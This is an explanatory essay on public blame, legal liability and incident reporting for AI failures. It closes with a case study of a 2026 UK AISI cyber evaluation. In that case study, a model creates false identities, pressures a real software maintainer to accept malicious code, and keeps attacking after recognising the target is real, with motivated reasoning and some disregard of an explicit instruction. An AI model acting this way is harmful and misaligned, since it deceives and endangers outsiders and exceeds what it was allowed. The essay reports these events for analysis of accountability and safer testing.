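| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

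The first three studies took place in 2016 and 2017, before the Tempe crash, so news of it could not have influenced the answers. Participants in these studies blamed the machine less when a human was also in the car. In the first study, a machine that failed to steer away from the pedestrian scored 57 when its backup was a person and 68 when its backup was another machine, though it had done the same thing in both cases.

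Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore be too lenient towards car makers. The effect went in the same direction in all five studies, but a difference of less than three points among ordinary Americans is a weak basis for that prediction. In the Key Largo case, the jury punished Tesla even though it put most of the blame on the driver.

A similar pattern appears in office work. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. A two-member team at a bank had caused harm, such as rejecting loan applicants because of their background, and nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. Participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even if they had to imagine being that human themselves. The researchers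 attribute this to autonomy, because people assume that an AI works within limits others have set and that its human colleague could have overruled it. All four studies were about bank loans, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

People can also expect users to protect themselves. In interviews described in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), many participants faulted the person talking to a misbehaving AI for not walking away or switching to another model. Others blamed the programmer or developer.

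### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Giving an AI a personality may shift blame slightly from the company to the machine. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested this with a story about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. For some of the 101 participants, the AI was called Tony and described as "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar". Participants then divided up the responsibility. Tony received 10 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the nameless AI, and the company received 23 per cent when the AI was Tony, compared with 29 per cent when it was nameless. Both differences were barely statistically significant, and only under a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction.

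In another of the three studies, 163 people rated each party separately, so the scores did not have to add up to a fixed total. They again blamed the humanlike AI more, but they did not blame the company less. The company's smaller share of blame in the first case may therefore be partly due to the scoring method, since any share given to the AI had to come from someone else.

In the oven experiments, people blamed the oven, manufacturer and regulator less when a cartoon character called IntelliChef controlled the sensor. This suggests that such a character may reduce the blame companies receive, but *Smart Products* compared these participants with people from an earlier experiment instead of randomly assigning both groups at the same time.

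Humanlike wording, without a character, appears to have little effect on how people assign responsibility. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people articles about AI that were nearly identical except for phrases such as "how they think", where the plainer version said "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by their responsibility for various harms. The wording had little or no effect on the rankings. But the rankings may be hard to change in one sitting, because frightening articles about AI catastrophe, read by a separate group, also hardly changed how people ranked users and developers, even though they changed opinions on other matters.

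A jury has to divide the fault in a case but cannot assign any to software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business data. At first they could blame the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, or the AI itself, and 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

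The table shows how one juror did this in the manuscript case, next to two ways of reassigning the AI's 15 per cent.

| | First answer | If the company took the AI's share | If the other shares grew in proportion | The juror's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| Company | 40% | 55% | 47% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 35% | 41% | 45% |
| AI | 15% | – | – | – |

This juror reduced the company's share even though there was more blame to assign. If the injury was worth $100,000 and the law deducted the victim's share, the change would cost the victim $15,000. Few jurors went that far. In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with more blame than before, but they gained more than a proportional share in only 27 per cent.

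No comparison group answered twice without hearing about the legal rule, so second thoughts may explain some of the change in answers. It is also debatable whether the company should take the AI's whole share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an employer must answer for an employee's share, and that treating an AI the same way would stop a company from using its software's "autonomy" as an excuse.

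### The word "experiment"

Calling a product a "beta" usually serves to excuse its failures, but calling something an "experiment" can be an accusation. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively. When the results came out in 2014, many people were angry that Facebook had experimented on users' emotions without asking them. Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw every day, but that had caused much less protest.

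*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, a 2019 paper by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People generally accepted either of two policies when asked about it alone, but more of them objected to a randomized experiment comparing the two. For example, they accepted a hospital printing a safety checklist on doctors' badges, or hanging it on the wall, more readily than a trial to find out which worked better.

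Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn disagreed. In *Critical Condition* (2020), they found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worse of the policies it tested. The two results can be compatible. Suppose three people in ten dislike the badges and a different three dislike the posters. Seven in ten would support each policy alone, but six in ten would dislike part of the trial, even if nobody minded experiments as such.

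Asking the same people about both policies and the experiment can settle this. Patrick Heck, Meyer and colleagues did so later in 2020 with 1,955 participants, many of whom disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies. Aversion to experiments therefore seems real, at least for some people and some policies.

Facebook's users may have disliked being experimented on, or they may have disliked a company hiding their friends' good news for any reason. They also had not given specific consent, which is a separate problem under van de Poel's conditions. None of this research dealt with a test that had gone wrong, so we cannot infer from it whether the word "experiment" increases or reduces blame once someone has been hurt.

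### How well blame follows the facts

Changing what people did can shift blame much more than changing the words used to describe it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI that stole money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, blame was 87 out of 100 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had only asked the AI to make money, blame was 50 for the user and 74 for the AI.

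The first version is a case of misuse, but the researchers varied the user's conduct, not the label. To test the label, they would have had to keep the conduct the same and vary only whether the company called it misuse. None of these experiments tested "misuse", "beta" or "glitch" in this way for an AI failure. The 75 per cent promised for the oven comes closest to "beta".

Carro and Lagnado also touched on the line between negligence and misconduct. In one story, the developer had skipped its safety tests. In another, the tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both stories, even though the law usually treats knowing about a danger as worse than failing to look for it. But the stories also differed in their users. The user was a criminal in the story where the developer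 knew of the danger and innocent in the other, so participants may have shifted some of the blame from the developer to the criminal.

In 2026 Killoran and Park proposed treating public blame as evidence about what failed. The car studies offer some support for this in simple cases. When only one driver made a mistake, participants in the first study by Awad and colleagues gave that driver about 64 points more blame than the other, and whether the driver was human made almost no difference. Blame is weaker evidence when several parties have failed, as in most of the cases from Tempe to Minab, because it then depends partly on who is human and what the manufacturer promised.

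In the car and hacking studies, participants also knew exactly who had done what. After a real failure, the public may have to rely on the company involved for that information, as it did at first after the Cruise crash.

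## Rules that separate an honest test failure from a culpable one

Aviation regulators, lawmakers and courts have long had to decide which failures to forgive. Their rules mostly depend on what people knew, how much care they took and what they reported afterwards. A company usually can't get lenient treatment just by calling its product a test. Most of these rules also separate punishment from compensation, so a company can avoid a fine and still have to pay the person it injured.

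### Why aviation forgives some mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by creating a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA has no power to punish pilots and removes their names before it shares what they report. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it learns of the violation another way. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. It also excludes pilots who prove to be unqualified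 and those the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

The argument for leniency is that punishment deters people from admitting errors nobody else has noticed. A pilot who descends too early but lands safely may keep quiet if they could lose their licence for admitting it, and then the next crew gets no warning. Some evidence comes from Denmark, where a law passed in 2001 made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so leniency may not explain the whole increase, and more reports do not prove that flying became safer.

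Safety specialists call this approach just culture. A 2014 EU regulation on aviation reporting protects people whose actions were "commensurate with their experience and training", but not those responsible for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The psychologist James Reason, who helped popularise the idea, suggested asking whether someone else with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. The nurse in the hospital example would probably pass this test, since most nurses would trust a program after several hundred correct recommendations. Rafaela Vasquez would probably fail it, although other Uber operators had also used their phones. People who conceal what happened don't qualify for leniency, because the regulator offers it in exchange for information.

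### What companies would have to give in return

Companies that ask for room to make mistakes do not always offer that information. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports, and Tesla blacks out the descriptions in nearly all of its reports. By contrast, under the FAA's separate programme for companies, an airline avoids a fine only if it reports an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation at once and makes a repair that the agency accepts.

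Another objection is that people outside the company bear the risk. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, but software developers are rarely exposed to the danger their systems create. Elaine Herzberg and Naibel Benavides Leon never agreed to take part in a test. If a regulator waives a fine, the government loses some money, but if the law waived damages, the injured person would pay for a failure that the company learned from. This is a good reason to limit leniency to punishment and still require companies to pay damages.

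Just culture also began as a way to protect front-line workers, who have little control over their equipment, staffing or schedules. In the Uber case, prosecutors charged only the front-line worker.

### Supervised trials in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, offers companies a bargain similar to the one the FAA offers airlines. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system under a public authority's supervision, following a plan the two have agreed on. Article 57 exempts participants from fines under the Act if they keep to the plan and its conditions and follow the authority's guidance "in good faith". They remain liable for any damage the experiment causes to third parties. The authority can suspend the trial if it finds a significant risk that the company cannot effectively reduce.

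The Act originally gave each EU country until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. They also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Many companies will face those duties only after the sandboxes have opened.

Companies can also test some high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Article 60 limits these tests to six months, with a possible six-month extension. A national authority must approve the test, although in many cases the company can go ahead if it gets no answer within 30 days. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

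These rules come close to van de Poel's conditions for an acceptable experiment, but they give bystanders no right to refuse, because the Act defines the subject of a test as a person who participates in it. Cars mostly fall under separate EU vehicle law, but a test of another kind of system could affect someone who never agreed to it. That person could only claim compensation afterwards.

### American proposals to waive the rules

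In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI companies ask the government to waive or modify federal regulations. The White House science office would run the programme. Each waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten years in total. Applicants would have to explain the risks and how they planned to reduce them, and report any harm within 72 hours. Texas already runs a sandbox under state law, in which companies can test AI for up to three years without being punished by the state for breaking the rules it has waived.

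The European sandbox keeps the rules in place and forgives companies that try to follow them, while Cruz's bill would remove the rule for the length of the waiver. That could also weaken victims' lawsuits. In many American courts, breaching a safety regulation is strong evidence of negligence, and a company with a waiver would not have breached the waived rule. Cruz's supporters can reasonably reply that some regulations were written for older technology and protect nobody when applied to AI. But ten years is a long time for an experiment. If a product still needs a waiver after eight years on sale, it would make more sense to change the rule for everyone or enforce it.

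### Product liability when nobody could have known

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not harms such as discrimination or a wrongly deleted post.

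A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so it does not matter what the company's own engineers knew. The vendor in the hospital example would lose, because anyone could have found the confusion of pounds and kilograms by typing in a weight. A language model that fails in a new way is a harder case. Its developer would have to show that no method available at the time could have revealed the fault, not just that its own tests missed it.

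The defence also becomes harder to use over time. It depends on what people could have discovered both when the product went on sale and while the manufacturer still controlled it, for example through software updates. If researchers publish a detection method a year after release, a company that still updates the product can no longer rely on the argument that no one could have detected the fault at release. EU countries may exclude the defence, within limits.

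A "beta" label gives a company little protection under these rules. Warnings can affect how much safety people are entitled to expect, but according to the directive's preamble, they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability to people it injures.

Blaming the operator would also help a manufacturer less under the directive. If a defect and another person's carelessness together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim the full amount and can then try to recover some of it from the other person. If a European court had heard the Key Largo case and found the car defective, it would not have reduced Tesla's compensatory damages to reflect George McGee's share of the fault. But the directive provides only for compensation, so it would not have allowed the punitive damages.

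### What reasonable care requires of developers and users

Most other claims for accidental harm in Britain and the United States depend on negligence, which the American judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula in 1947. Under his formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

Suppose the hospital's vendor could have spent $20,000 to test its program with weights in pounds. Without the test, there was a 1 in 100 chance of an injury costing $5 million. The expected loss was $50,000, more than the price of the test, so omitting it was negligent. If the chance had been 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would have been $5,000, and a court that relied only on the formula would excuse the vendor.

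When a technology is experimental in van de Poel's sense, nobody knows how likely it is to cause harm, so a developer can fairly say that it could not have calculated the danger. A careful developer would still start small and watch closely, because those precautions also help against risks that nobody has measured.

Following common practice is not always a defense to negligence. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The argument that Tesla met industry standards is therefore more useful against punitive damages, which require something close to recklessness, than against an ordinary negligence claim.

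Courts apply the same standard to organisations that use AI built by someone else. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had wrongly told a man he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

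Individual users also have duties. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after one of them used ChatGPT for research and they filed a brief citing nonexistent court decisions it had generated. The fine was for breaching court rules and did not come from a negligence claim, but the judge's reasoning resembles just culture. He saw nothing inherently improper in using AI for legal work, and he wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had promptly admitted what they had done. Instead, they stood by the decisions after opposing counsel reported being unable to find them.

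### Britain's answer to who is driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle much of the responsibility before any harm occurs, whereas negligence cases decide it afterwards. The government must authorise a car before it can legally count as self-driving, and the car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The company behind the car then answers to the regulator for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding, but must take over when the car signals them to. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

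This immunity would not have helped Vasquez or McGee, because it covers only authorised cars. The person supervising a test car or a Level 2 system is still the driver. The Act does protect buyers from confusing the two kinds of car, by letting the government reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles and by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead people about whether it can drive itself.

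The Act also treats concealment much more harshly than error. A company commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the regulator or gives false information, and the offence is more serious if the hidden danger kills or badly injures someone. Under the Act, separate inspectors investigate crashes to find out what went wrong, not to assign blame. The government aims to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well punishing concealment will fit with no-blame investigations.

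### Which failures count as incidents

A duty to report covers only the events that the law defines as incidents. Suppose a program's error leads to an overdose being prepared, but a nurse notices in time and throws the syringe away. The program has made the same error as it would have if the patient had been injected, but because nobody has been hurt, the law may not require a report.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that definitions differ on whether such a near miss counts as an incident. The public AI Incident Database would accept it because its definition includes "near harm". The OECD requires actual harm and would call the nurse's discovery a hazard, its term for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

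The EU AI Act also makes companies report a failure only if it causes actual harm. Its "serious incidents" include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The vendor would have to report the child's kidney damage but not the discarded syringe. A company has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents.

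California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report one kind of event before any harm occurs: a model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Developers do not have to report deception that happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. New York has adopted the same definition of a reportable event, replacing an earlier version that depended on at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

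Rules that require reports only after harm miss warnings like the one United's crew could have given TWA. But if companies had to report every error that might have hurt someone, regulators would receive far more reports than they could read, because language models make mistakes all the time. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for this. Automated monitoring cannot fill the gap by itself. In one analysis they cite, people reported about 38 per cent of the incidents in generative AI cloud services, and automated monitors caught the rest.

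### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, was testing how well several models could hack by asking them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project unrelated to the test. It had created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

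UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such events into contextual factors (such as the task and the tools), system factors (such as training) and the model's reasoning errors. In this case, those categories correspond roughly to the tester, the developer and the model.

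#### The tester

To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

AISI listed its own mistakes. It had no monitoring designed to track the test as it ran. It had set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the model to treat them as unsolvable within the rules. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

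Experts disagreed about how bad this was. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he also discussed the need for purpose-built monitoring. AISI said its choices were common practice in the field, but as the tugboat owners found, common practice can be careless. Live monitoring was an obvious precaution for a hacking test on the open internet. Its absence looks like negligence in the everyday sense, but a legal claim would probably fail without any damage.

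Nothing published so far suggests recklessness or concealment. AISI stopped the test within about an hour of discovering the problem, told the public within a week, and arranged a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. But AISI was generous to itself in saying the incident "occurred in a controlled evaluation", because the model had been contacting real people on the open internet for up to three days before AISI noticed.

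UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and changing how it designs evaluations. It now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

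#### The developer

Anthropic, which did not run the test, first directed attention to the testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the incident showed the need for a wider conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely. Anthropic later acknowledged that failures in both security controls and model behaviour had contributed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that in October the company called the model's use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

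That is a misconduct label, but it applies to software, which nobody can fine or dismiss. The label also leaves open whether Anthropic should have found the problem first. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's October report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), offers evidence on that question. The researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges with no connection to the real internet and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

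| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it tried |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Behaviour this frequent should not be hard to find if someone looks for it. The researchers ran the challenges with Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic had released in 2025, so the defence that nobody could have found the fault would be weak. But they designed the challenges after the incident, when they already knew what to look for. The result therefore shows that Anthropic could have found the fault, but does not establish that a careful developer would have.

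The repair is also hard to judge. Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5, but the newer Anthropic models more often recognised that they were being tested, so they might act differently outside a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training explains the improvement. eWeek reported that Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs in Anthropic's own simulations, down from roughly 80 per cent for its predecessor.

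#### The model

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had good reason to treat them as simulated, its conduct would look more like a mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by taking the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person, and letting the model continue in a simulation.

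After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack was outside the task and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 31 per cent.

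The model often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file that programmers commonly use to instruct AI coding assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing the task, though they describe their evidence for this as indirect.

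In a person, the gap between these answers and actions would be strong evidence of recklessness. Its meaning is less clear in a model, which may behave differently when answering a question than when partway through a long task. The researchers also relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused its actions. "Dishonesty" is still a useful description for engineers, because it identifies behaviour that tighter internet controls would contain but not correct. Assessing blame, however, requires looking at the people who trained the model and those who connected it to the internet.

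#### Whether anyone had to report it

Most of the definitions of an incident would not have required a report.

| Definition | Would the AISI case count? |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, as a near harm |
| OECD | Probably only as a hazard, because AISI found no resulting harm |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Probably not, for the same reason |
| California's SB 53 and New York's version | Probably not, because the model deceived outsiders, not its developer, and nobody was hurt |

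Even counting the case is difficult. AISI called it one incident, but a database could list it as ten runs or 19 actions.

The public therefore learned of it largely because AISI chose to disclose it. On 30 July, Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In these, its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. If AISI had read such a report a week earlier, it might have reconsidered its own internet access in time.

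After the incident, Anthropic paused some external cyber tests, and eWeek reported that the company did not send its next model to AISI for testing before release. If AISI's disclosure contributed to that decision, other testers have a reason not to disclose their failures. Confidential reporting in aviation was meant to solve this problem.
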